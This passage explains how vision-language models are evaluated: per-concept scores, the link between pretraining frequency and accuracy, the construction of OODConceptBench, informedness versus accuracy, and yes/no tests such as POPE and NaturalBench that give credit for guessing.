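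The last two columns weight every combination or concept equally, so the last one is a small per-concept score. It shows changes that barely affect overall accuracy. The extra training has the model match a hidden concept word to the same word in a question about a very different picture, and group questions that need the same skill. This training added 2.0 points on new concepts and 1.5 on new combinations, but only 0.1 on the ordinary VQA v2 test (from 69.99 to 70.09 percent).

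The models' ranking can also change from one concept to another. X-Att has the second-lowest mean over the ten concepts but the highest score on zebras, at 64.9 percent, which is 4.2 points above the model with extra training. If the zebra test had 200 questions, the minimum, each score would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

The base model scored 74 percent on questions about surfers and 39 percent on questions about flags. People may ask harder questions about flags, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that flags are harder to recognise. The comparison also lacks a copy of each model trained with nothing held out, so the base model's 48 percent on counting vehicles could mean that its counting skill transferred badly, or just that vehicles are hard to count.

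The concepts were also new only in a limited sense. All the models used image features from an existing object detector, which had probably been trained on images of zebras. The second setting holds out questions based on their wording, so "What animal is this?" could apparently stay in the training data with the answer "zebra".

### Estimating how often a model met a concept

Researchers cannot hold out a concept such as zebras from a model that has already trained on much of the web, but they can estimate how often the concept occurred in the training data and compare that frequency with the model's accuracy on questions about it.

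Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for 4,029 concepts taken from 27 test datasets. They searched the captions of several open training datasets, the largest with 400 million images, for each concept's words. A separate model tagged the images with the concepts they appeared to show. An example counted only if both the caption and the image contained the concept, because in 5 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset, the two had no concept in common.

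Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(frequency).

Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore produced the same gain as going from 100,000 to 1 million. The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test sets, and also for models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

They then collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, were up to 20 points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. Larger models were closing the gap. These 2024 results cover classification, image search and image generation, not question answering.

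Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, extended the idea to VQA, using pairs of concepts. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

PMI = log[p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B))].

If 1 caption in 100 mentions a dog and 1 in 1,000 mentions a sofa, both would appear by chance in 1 caption in 100,000. If both actually appear in 1 in 10,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10. For each VQA question, the study took the concepts in the question and the reference answer and averaged the PMI over all pairs. It then tested LLaVA-1.5, built on a CLIP model whose training captions are public. On open-ended VQA v2 questions, accuracy was 15 points higher for the 5 percent of questions with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest, while the difference on yes/no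 questions was 4 points.

Accuracy on "zebra" depends partly on what else the question mentions. When the right answer was "yes", the model was also more likely to give it if the concepts in the question had high PMI, meaning they often occurred together. This suggests that some of those correct answers were guesses.

Researchers can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they have to use substitutes. In *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o tried to identify what players had built in Minecraft. Its accuracy correlated with how often the answer occurs in a large text collection, at 0.77 or 0.85 depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. Both correlations are between group averages, so they overstate how well frequency predicts accuracy on a single answer.

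Substitute measures of a concept's rarity can mislead. One reason is that developers change the natural frequencies of concepts in training. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a procedure for giving rare visual knowledge more weight. Measures of rarity can also disagree. *Think Before You Link* (2026), on matching names in text and images to Wikipedia entries, found accuracy drops of up to 37.7 percent for entities with few page views and 37.0 percent for entities rated rare by another kind of measure, but the two approaches identified largely different entities.

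Rarity can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to vision. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system answering questions about pictured entities scored 74.3 percent on entities with over 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2 percent on those with under 100. But in 26 percent of the failures examined, the entity was missing from the reference collection the system searches.

### OODConceptBench

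Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, chose the concepts directly instead of using frequency estimates. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench (October 2026), has 560 concept phrases in seven categories of 80: things that change over time, fictional or synthetic things, cultural blind spots, fine detail and texture, unusual surroundings, unusual viewpoints, and images in which text conflicts with what is shown.

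They collected images by web search and with image generators, and removed unusable files, which left 46,833. One CLIP model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, then filtered the images in three steps:

1. It removed images too similar to the 1,000 common ImageNet categories, leaving 34,963.
2. It removed images too similar to a bank of 200 rarer reference concepts. The remaining 30,752 images form the first level, L1.
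3. From L1, it selected the images that matched their own concept phrase least well. These 14,285 images form the harder second level, L2.

The benchmark uses concept phrases instead of questions. A model compares each image with the text "a photo of" followed by the concept phrase, and counts as recognising the concept if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Luo and colleagues set each model's threshold so that only about 5 percent of 2,000 ordinary images would match any of the benchmark's phrases. This test is easier than naming the concept, because a model passes even if another phrase matches the image better.

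They tested 37 CLIP-style models released between 2021 and 2025. The best, EVA02-L/14, scored 79.8 percent on L1 and 59.6 percent on L2. Every model scored lower on L2 than on L1.

Overall scores hid large differences between categories. Averaged over all models, recognition on L2 was 68.9 percent for fictional and synthetic things but 24.6 percent for fine detail and texture. Between 2021 and 2025, average recognition on L1 rose in six categories but fell by 11.6 points for cultural blind spots. The overall score also counts every image equally, so on L2 things that change over time carry 28 percent of the weight and cultural blind spots 7 percent.

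### How the choice of one CLIP model shapes the levels

One of the 37 models tested was also used to build the two levels. It recognised 60.5 percent of L1 and 15.0 percent of L2, and the selection rule explains almost all of this drop. An image entered L2 if the model measured its similarity to its phrase as below 0.3031, and the model's recognition threshold in the test was 0.2949. The model therefore had to recognise every L1 image outside L2, and within L2 it could recognise only those with a similarity between 0.2949 and 0.3031. The published scores match this exactly, since all 16,467 images outside L2 plus 15.0 percent of L2 make 60.5 percent of L1.

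The drop among the other models is better evidence, especially among those from other developers. It suggests that images which match their phrase poorly according to one CLIP model tend to do so according to others. The match could be poor because the concept is hard to recognise or because the image does not show it. Luo and colleagues checked by hand that the files were usable, but they kept the concept assigned to each image and left errors from the web search to the later filters. The third filter selects the images that match their phrase worst, which would concentrate such errors in L2. Web images make up 48 percent of L1 and 62 percent of L2.

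EVA02-L/14's results imply that it recognised about 97 percent of the L1 images outside L2, so 93 percent of its failures on L1 are images in L2. Checking a sample of those failures could show how many were the model's errors. Until someone does that, nobody knows how close to 100 percent a perfect model would score.

The choice of builder also distorts comparisons over time. These are the average scores by year of release, in percent:

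| Year | Models | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, including the one used to build L2. L2 consists of images that this model matched poorly, so it is unusually hard for the other versions too. That probably explains why the average rose by 26 points on L2 between 2021 and 2022 but by only 12 on L1.

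Luo and colleagues conclude that later models are not necessarily better at recognising these concepts. The fall in 2023 only weakly supports this, because that year's group includes the small and medium versions of DataComp, which scored 1.3 and 25.1 percent on L1. Without these two, the 2023 averages are 70.0 percent on L1 and 46.2 percent on L2, which removes most of the fall. The 2025 group is four versions of one model, SigLIP2.

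Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the images in each level depend on the builder and its thresholds. L2 has 14,285 images, but moving the third threshold by up to 5 percent can shrink it to 10,396 or expand it to 18,560. A stronger design would use several unrelated models to select the hard images and test only models that took no part in the selection.

### Does word frequency predict which emotions a model recognises?

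Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested the link between frequency and accuracy on models that answer in words. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL short videos of people and asked the models to choose among 11 emotions. The test had 45 videos per emotion, so common emotions could not dominate the score.

These models' training data are not public, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated each emotion's frequency from how often its name occurs in Google Books. They compared this with the model's F1 score for the emotion, which combines precision and recall. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen with English word frequency, and 0.63 and 0.75 with Chinese. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness, and Qwen's was 0.54 and 0.00.

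With only 11 emotions, these correlations are imprecise. For Gemini and English, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Books are also an indirect guide to the captions of web images, since words like "neutral" have many uses unrelated to faces. Agarwal and colleagues describe the measure as correlative, not causal.

They base their case for a causal link partly on Qwen's mistakes. The model labelled 25 of the 45 helpless people "neutral" but never labelled a neutral person "helpless". They argue that if the two emotions merely looked alike, the errors would go both ways, so the model must be falling back on common categories.

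However, their own results show the same imbalance for happiness, a common emotion, as for anxiety, a rare one. Qwen labelled 18 of the 45 happy people "neutral" and only one neutral person "happy". Both imbalances could also arise because a faint expression is easy to miss and a face without a visible expression looks neutral, whether or not the emotion's name is common.

Fine-tuning gives somewhat better evidence. After Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen on videos spread evenly over the emotions, it answered "neutral" about 59 times instead of 190, and its average F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.315. F1 for helplessness rose from 0.00 to 0.28, so the model learned something about it. But the model also answered "helplessness" 117 times, more than any other emotion, although only 45 of the videos showed it. F1 for disappointment fell from 0.07 to 0.04. Agarwal and colleagues did not fine-tune a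 second copy of Qwen on the same number of videos with the emotions in their natural proportions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from balancing the emotions and how much from fine-tuning on the task at all.

### What a per-concept score requires

A true per-concept score would average the accuracy on each concept's questions, weighting every concept equally. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) notes that averaging over every image-concept pair instead gives frequent concepts more weight.

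Scoring by concept first requires a concept label for every question. Whitehead and colleagues took theirs from the question's wording, which misses concepts that appear only in the answer. Models can now label images on a large scale. *VIGOR* (2026) used three language models to vote on a vocabulary, which ended up with 3,011 concepts, and GPT-5.4 to search the images for concepts that earlier labels had missed. Labels of this kind may be least reliable for rare concepts, which the score is supposed to test. They also record what an image shows, but a question about a photograph of zebras may be about the sky.

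Each concept also needs enough questions. At 50 percent accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of 3.5 points. OODConceptBench has about 28 images per concept on L2, so its standard error at that accuracy is 9.5 points per concept. That is adequate for an average over hundreds of concepts but not for deciding whether a model recognises one of them. The questions should also require similar skills for each concept, or the score will reflect differences like the one between surfers and flags.

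Finally, the score needs a rule for questions that involve several concepts. Suppose a model answers 9 of 10 questions about zebras alone correctly, 81 of 90 about cars alone, and 4 of 10 about a zebra and a car together:

| Rule | Zebra | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Count shared questions fully for both concepts | 65% | 85% |
| Count them half for each | 73% | 87% |
| Leave them out | 90% | 90% |

The model does equally well on zebras alone and cars alone, but under the first rule it appears much worse at zebras because they appear more often in shared questions, where the model does worse. Such questions are often harder, and *M3-VQA* (2026) found that accuracy fell as questions involved more entities, at least when models received all the evidence they needed. Leaving out shared questions removes the distortion, but also many of the questions people ask.

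A fourth option is to assign each question to its rarest concept. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP models on image search with combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so one rare object lowers predicted success even when the others are common. For objects that occur 1 million times and 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. Qu and Xie's results suggest that accuracy also depends on how often the concepts occur together, which this rule would ignore.

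No widely used VQA benchmark appears to meet all three requirements. VQA v2 has no official concept labels, and TDIUC scores questions by type. GQA comes closest because each question has a program and a scene graph that identify the objects involved. However, its standard scores do not include an average over concepts, so it has no rule for questions about several objects. Its validation set has 132,062 questions for 1,740 kinds of object, or about 76 per kind, but they are spread unevenly. A per-concept score based on GQA would therefore have to group the rarer objects or leave them out.

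## Informedness and yes/no tests: removing the credit for guessing

A score that gives every question type, answer or concept equal weight can still reward lucky guesses. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (Vickers, Monti and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving a dataset's natural imbalance alone and reporting accuracy alongside informedness, a score that gives no credit for guessing. W. J. Youden introduced the two-answer version in 1950 to rate diagnostic tests, and David Powers extended it to many answers in 2003.

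### Informedness on yes/no questions

With two possible answers,

informedness = accuracy where the right answer is "yes" + accuracy where it is "no" − 1.

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the same two accuracies, so informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Guessing scores 50 percent on balanced accuracy and zero on informedness.

If 90 of a test's 100 questions have the answer "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets those 90 right and the other 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 90 percent, its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, and its informedness is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

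Researchers often report two other scores for the same purpose. One is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each answer. The other is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the right ones, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The table compares three ways of answering the test, in percent:

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | Informedness |
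|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90 | 50 | 47.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess "yes" nine times in ten | 82 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model right on 81 of 90 "yes" and 8 of 10 "no" | 89 | 85 | 76.5 | 55.9 | 70 |

(The correlation for a constant answer is strictly undefined, and programs usually report it as zero.)

The model gets one fewer answer right than the constant "yes", but it is the only one of the three that can distinguish questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". Its MCC is lower than its informedness because MCC also depends on how often each kind of answer is correct when the model gives it, and only 8 of its 17 "no" answers are correct.

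Informedness is less precise than accuracy when one answer is rare. One of the two rates it combines is calculated here from ten questions, so informedness has a standard error of about 13 points, compared with 3 for accuracy.

### Extending it to many answers

Powers's version treats each answer as a bet. Let p_c be the share of questions whose right answer is c. A model that answers c wins 1/p_c if it is right and loses 1/(1 − p_c) if it is wrong, so a correct rare answer pays more than a correct common one. Someone who answers c without looking wins with probability p_c and breaks even on average:

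p_c × 1/p_c − (1 − p_c) × 1/(1 − p_c) = 0.

The score averages the winnings on each answer over all the questions, then weights them by b_c, the share of questions to which the model answered c. This simplifies to

informedness = Σ b_c × (r_c − f_c),

where r_c is how often the model answers c when c is right, and f_c is how often it answers c when something else is right. (The formula that Vickers and colleagues print selects questions by their right answer instead of the model's answer. Taken literally, it would give "always yes" a perfect score, which contradicts their definition.)

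Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest in proportion to their frequency. Then r_c is k + (1 − k)p_c and f_c is (1 − k)p_c. The difference is k for every answer, so informedness is k. Accuracy is higher, at k + (1 − k) × Σ p_c², because some guesses are correct.

### A simulated model that knows half the answers

Vickers and colleagues simulated such a model on both the original and balanced versions of GQA, with k set to 50 percent.

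On the large yes/no question types, such as whether an object exists, accuracy was about 75 percent and informedness about 50 percent, with or without balancing. Macro-F1 was also about 75 percent. On a large question type with many possible answers, accuracy was close to 50 percent because guesses are rarely right. Judged by accuracy, the model would therefore seem much better at yes/no questions, although it knows half the answers in both cases.

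According to the formula, this model's accuracy would be 91 percent if 90 percent of the answers were "yes". Balancing the dataset so that the two answers are equally common would lower it only to 75 percent, because half of all guesses would still be right. Vickers and colleagues conclude that balancing a dataset is the wrong way to correct evaluation. For one question type with only 46 questions, informedness was closer to 50 percent on the original data than on the balanced data.

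The simulated model guesses exactly as informedness assumes, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real models guess this way. Many base their guesses on the wording of each question. On TDIUC's presence questions, half of which have the answer "yes", the blind baseline scored 69 percent without any images, so its informedness is about 38 percent. Informedness removes the credit for guessing from how common each answer is overall, but not for guessing from the question's wording.

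### High informedness with failing rare answers

Vickers and colleagues then scored a real model, REUNITER, on KVQA, a dataset whose questions about images require facts from a knowledge base. These are some of the question types, with scores in percent:

| Question type | Distinct answers | Accuracy | Informedness | Macro-F1 | MCC, averaged over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop (needs a single fact) | 5,336 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
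| Intersection | 2 | 79.5 | 56.3 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| Boolean | 2 | 94.9 | 89.7 | 63.2 | 89.7 |
| Subtraction | 93 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| Spatial | 1,260 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

The model's accuracy is 12.6 points higher on intersection questions than on one-hop questions, but its informedness is 8.3 points lower. The order reverses because intersection questions have only two possible answers and are easy to guess. A developer deciding what to improve would choose differently depending on which score they used.

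On one-hop questions, informedness is almost as high as accuracy, while macro-F1 is only 10.8 percent. Vickers and colleagues explain that the model predicts certain popular answers much better than chance but does poorly on obscure ones. The 5,336 different answers are so unevenly distributed that their published entropy is 7.4 bits, the same as for about 170 equally common answers.

Accuracy, informedness and macro-F1 can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 100 questions ask for people's occupations. The answer is "actor" for 40 and "politician" for another 40, and each of the other 20 has a unique answer. A model gets every actor and politician right, but labels ten of the remaining people actors and ten politicians. Its accuracy is 80 percent and its informedness is 83 percent, but its macro-F1 is 8 percent because it scores zero on 20 of the 22 answers.

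Informedness stays high because it weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so an answer the model never gives has no weight. A score can therefore remove the credit for guessing without giving rare answers equal weight, or the reverse. TDIUC's N-MPT is designed to give rare answers equal weight.

Vickers and colleagues consider the low macro-F1 on one-hop questions, 10.8 percent, unfair to the model. That is reasonable if the purpose is to measure how often the model beats a guesser, but the score is a useful warning if the purpose is to find out whether the model can recognise or recall unusual things. Macro-F1 can also be fragile. On Boolean questions it is 63.2 percent, almost exactly two thirds of the accuracy. This would happen if the model had once given an answer other than the two valid ones and the program had averaged in a third F1 score of zero.

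Informedness is also harder to interpret than its definition suggests. Vickers and colleagues describe it as the proportion of decisions that are informed, but on subtraction questions it is higher than accuracy, even though a model can't know more answers than it gets right. They suggest that guessing earns less credit when there are many possible answers. This explains why the two scores might be close, but not why informedness is higher.

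The weighting can make informedness much higher than accuracy. For example, a test might have 100 questions about materials, 60 with the answer "wood" and two for each of 20 other materials. If a model gets the 40 rarer cases right but divides its answers to the "wood" questions evenly among the 20 other materials, its accuracy is 40 percent and its informedness is 97 percent. Informedness equals the share of questions a model answers without guessing only if that share is about the same for every answer, as it was for the simulated model. This is a good reason to report informedness alongside accuracy, not instead of it.

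Vickers and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No single number can fully describe a system. Informedness assumes that each answer is as frequent in testing as in training, and that an uninformed model guesses in proportion to those frequencies, so a model that guesses in another way may not score zero. The score also becomes unstable with fewer than about 50 questions.

### POPE and the habit of answering "no"

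Many tests of current vision-language models use yes/no questions, which are the easiest to get right by guessing. POPE, one of the best known, uses questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph to test whether models report objects that aren't there. Half the correct answers are "yes", so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent, and informedness is twice the accuracy minus one.

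Recent open models do well on it. *BOS Summary* reports an accuracy of 89.23 percent and a macro-F1 of 89.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which corresponds to an informedness of about 78. The published accuracy and macro-F1 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B are 83.53 percent and 83.19.

When the two answers are equally common, macro-F1 stays close to accuracy even if a model favours one of them. A model with 69 percent accuracy on one answer and 98 percent on the other has an overall accuracy of 83.5 percent and a macro-F1 of about 83.2, similar to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores. The close scores of the two models therefore don't rule out such a preference. Only the separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" could do that.

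Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, give figures that let us calculate those accuracies. They collected common objects that are easy to miss because they are marginal to the scene or look unusual. They found these objects using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, and put those that both models matched poorly into a harder set. For each object, they asked whether the image contains it and whether the image does not contain it. The right answers are opposite, so always giving the same answer again scores 50 percent.

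These are results for the harder set of street scenes, in percent:

| | Accuracy | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 51.7 | 9.1 | 94.4 | 3.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 51.1 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 65.1 | 52.8 | 17.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.2 | 41.8 | 30.6 | −27.5 |

DeepSeek-VL2-Small answered "yes" to only 7 percent of the questions. InternVL2-8B had nearly the same accuracy and informedness, but it answered "yes" to 36 percent. Informedness shows that both models did little better than guessing, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-VL2-Small nearly always answered "no".

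The negative questions make the scores harder to interpret. When asked directly, DeepSeek-VL2-Small denied 91 percent of the objects, all of which were in the images. When asked whether the image does not contain a car, its "no" counted as correct, but in ordinary English it could also mean "no, there isn't one". A model that missed the car and took the wording literally would answer "yes" and get both questions wrong. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 36 percent may partly reflect this. A model that gives the same answer to both questions can therefore score higher than one that misjudges the image consistently.

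The habit also depends on the images. On the harder set of everyday photographs, DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 75.2 percent and got 54.3 percent of the "yes" answers right. Most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### What happens when the visual evidence is weakened

A model could score high on POPE by seeing the object or by inferring it from the rest of the scene. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3, by degrading the images while keeping the questions the same.

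With intact images, the seven models scored 94 to 98 percent on POPE. With three quarters of the image area blacked out, they scored 76 to 81 percent. Without any image, six scored 50 or 51 percent and Gemma 3 scored 57. The models clearly use the image, but Lan and colleagues argue that accuracy falls too little for the amount of evidence removed.

The credit for guessing accounts for some of this apparent stability. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell only from 96 to 81 percent, but its informedness fell from 92 to 62. The seven models lost between 32 and 41 percent of their original informedness. They may also have kept some accuracy because the remaining part of the image could still show the object.

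Lan and colleagues therefore removed the object itself, using only questions whose original answer was "yes":

| Change to the image | Share of "yes" answers across models |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| The object's pixels painted black | 67–94% |
| A whole rectangle around the object painted black | 44–84% |
| The object replaced by an unrelated one (six models) | 27–63% |

Painting only the object's pixels black leaves its outline, which may be enough to identify it. The rectangle hides the outline, and the replacement also puts something else in the object's place, so answering "yes" after a replacement is harder to justify. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for 63 percent of the replaced objects and Qwen3-VL-32B for 35 percent. A few of these answers could be right if the photograph contained a second object of the same kind, but the rates suggest that the models often infer an object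 from its surroundings.

Adding "unknown" as a third option changed little in most conditions. When there was no image, InternVL3-8B chose it 11 percent of the time and the other six models never did. When heavy noise covered the image, two models chose it often, Gemma 3 for 78 percent of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81 percent. In general, though, these models guess when they can't see the image, and a yes/no test counts half of those guesses as correct.

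### Images that contradict common sense

Images that contradict common sense can also separate answers based on the image from answers based on prior expectations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used VLind-Bench-LP, which pairs each such image with a statement to judge true or false. Nine models scored 53 to 71 percent, far below the usual scores on POPE.

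Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also measured how strongly each answer depended on the text. Their method hides different parts of the image and question and measures how each part moves the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone. The score, called language prior bias (LPB), is high when the words move the model towards that answer and the image does little to counter them. When they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by LPB, accuracy fell from 96 percent in the lowest group to 15 percent in the highest.

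The design of the test explains part of this result. Each image contradicts common sense, so the answer a model would give from the text alone is usually wrong, and a score that measures closeness to that answer will predict errors. On VLind-Bench-LP, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 84 percent of the time across all nine models. The link is much weaker on ordinary questions. On POPE, where only Qwen3-VL-8B was tested, the figure was 63 percent, and chance would give 50. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected a weaker link there because errors on POPE have many other causes.

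The same problem affects their attempts to improve the models. Adding a penalty on LPB to the fine-tuning raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by 4.5 points on average. But a model that learns to avoid its text-only answer will gain on any test where that answer is usually wrong, as some methods did on VQA-CP. Only a test on ordinary questions can show whether such a model also uses the image better.

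They also searched for instructions that lowered LPB on the 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly, which corrected 113 of the answers. Each question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The result doesn't show how many right answers the same search would have made wrong.

### Giving credit only for complete groups

*NaturalBench* (2024) addresses guessing by scoring answers in groups. Each group combines two photographs with two questions, chosen so that each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model earns the group's point only if it answers all four combinations correctly. This extends the idea of the balanced pairs in VQA v2.

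A model that always answers "yes", or that uses only the question, gets half of the individual yes/no answers right but no complete group. Group scoring therefore removes the credit for using clues in the wording, which informedness does not. Random guessing still gets one yes/no group in 16 completely right, or about 6 percent.

When a test consists of pairs with one "yes" and one "no" answer, informedness equals the share of pairs with both answers right, which is the group score, minus the share with both wrong. A pair with one right answer adds nothing to either score. On *OODBench*'s pairs of opposite questions, DeepSeek-VL2-Small had an accuracy of 51.7 percent, but its group score would be at most 9.1 percent because it got only that share of the "yes" answers right.

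A group score also falls quickly with ordinary errors. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, answers every question correctly in 66 percent of groups of four. At 80 percent accuracy, that falls to 41 percent. A low group score can come from scattered mistakes as well as from ignoring the image. Comparing the group score with accuracy on single questions helps distinguish the two, because a model that ignores the image gets far fewer groups fully right than independent errors would predict.
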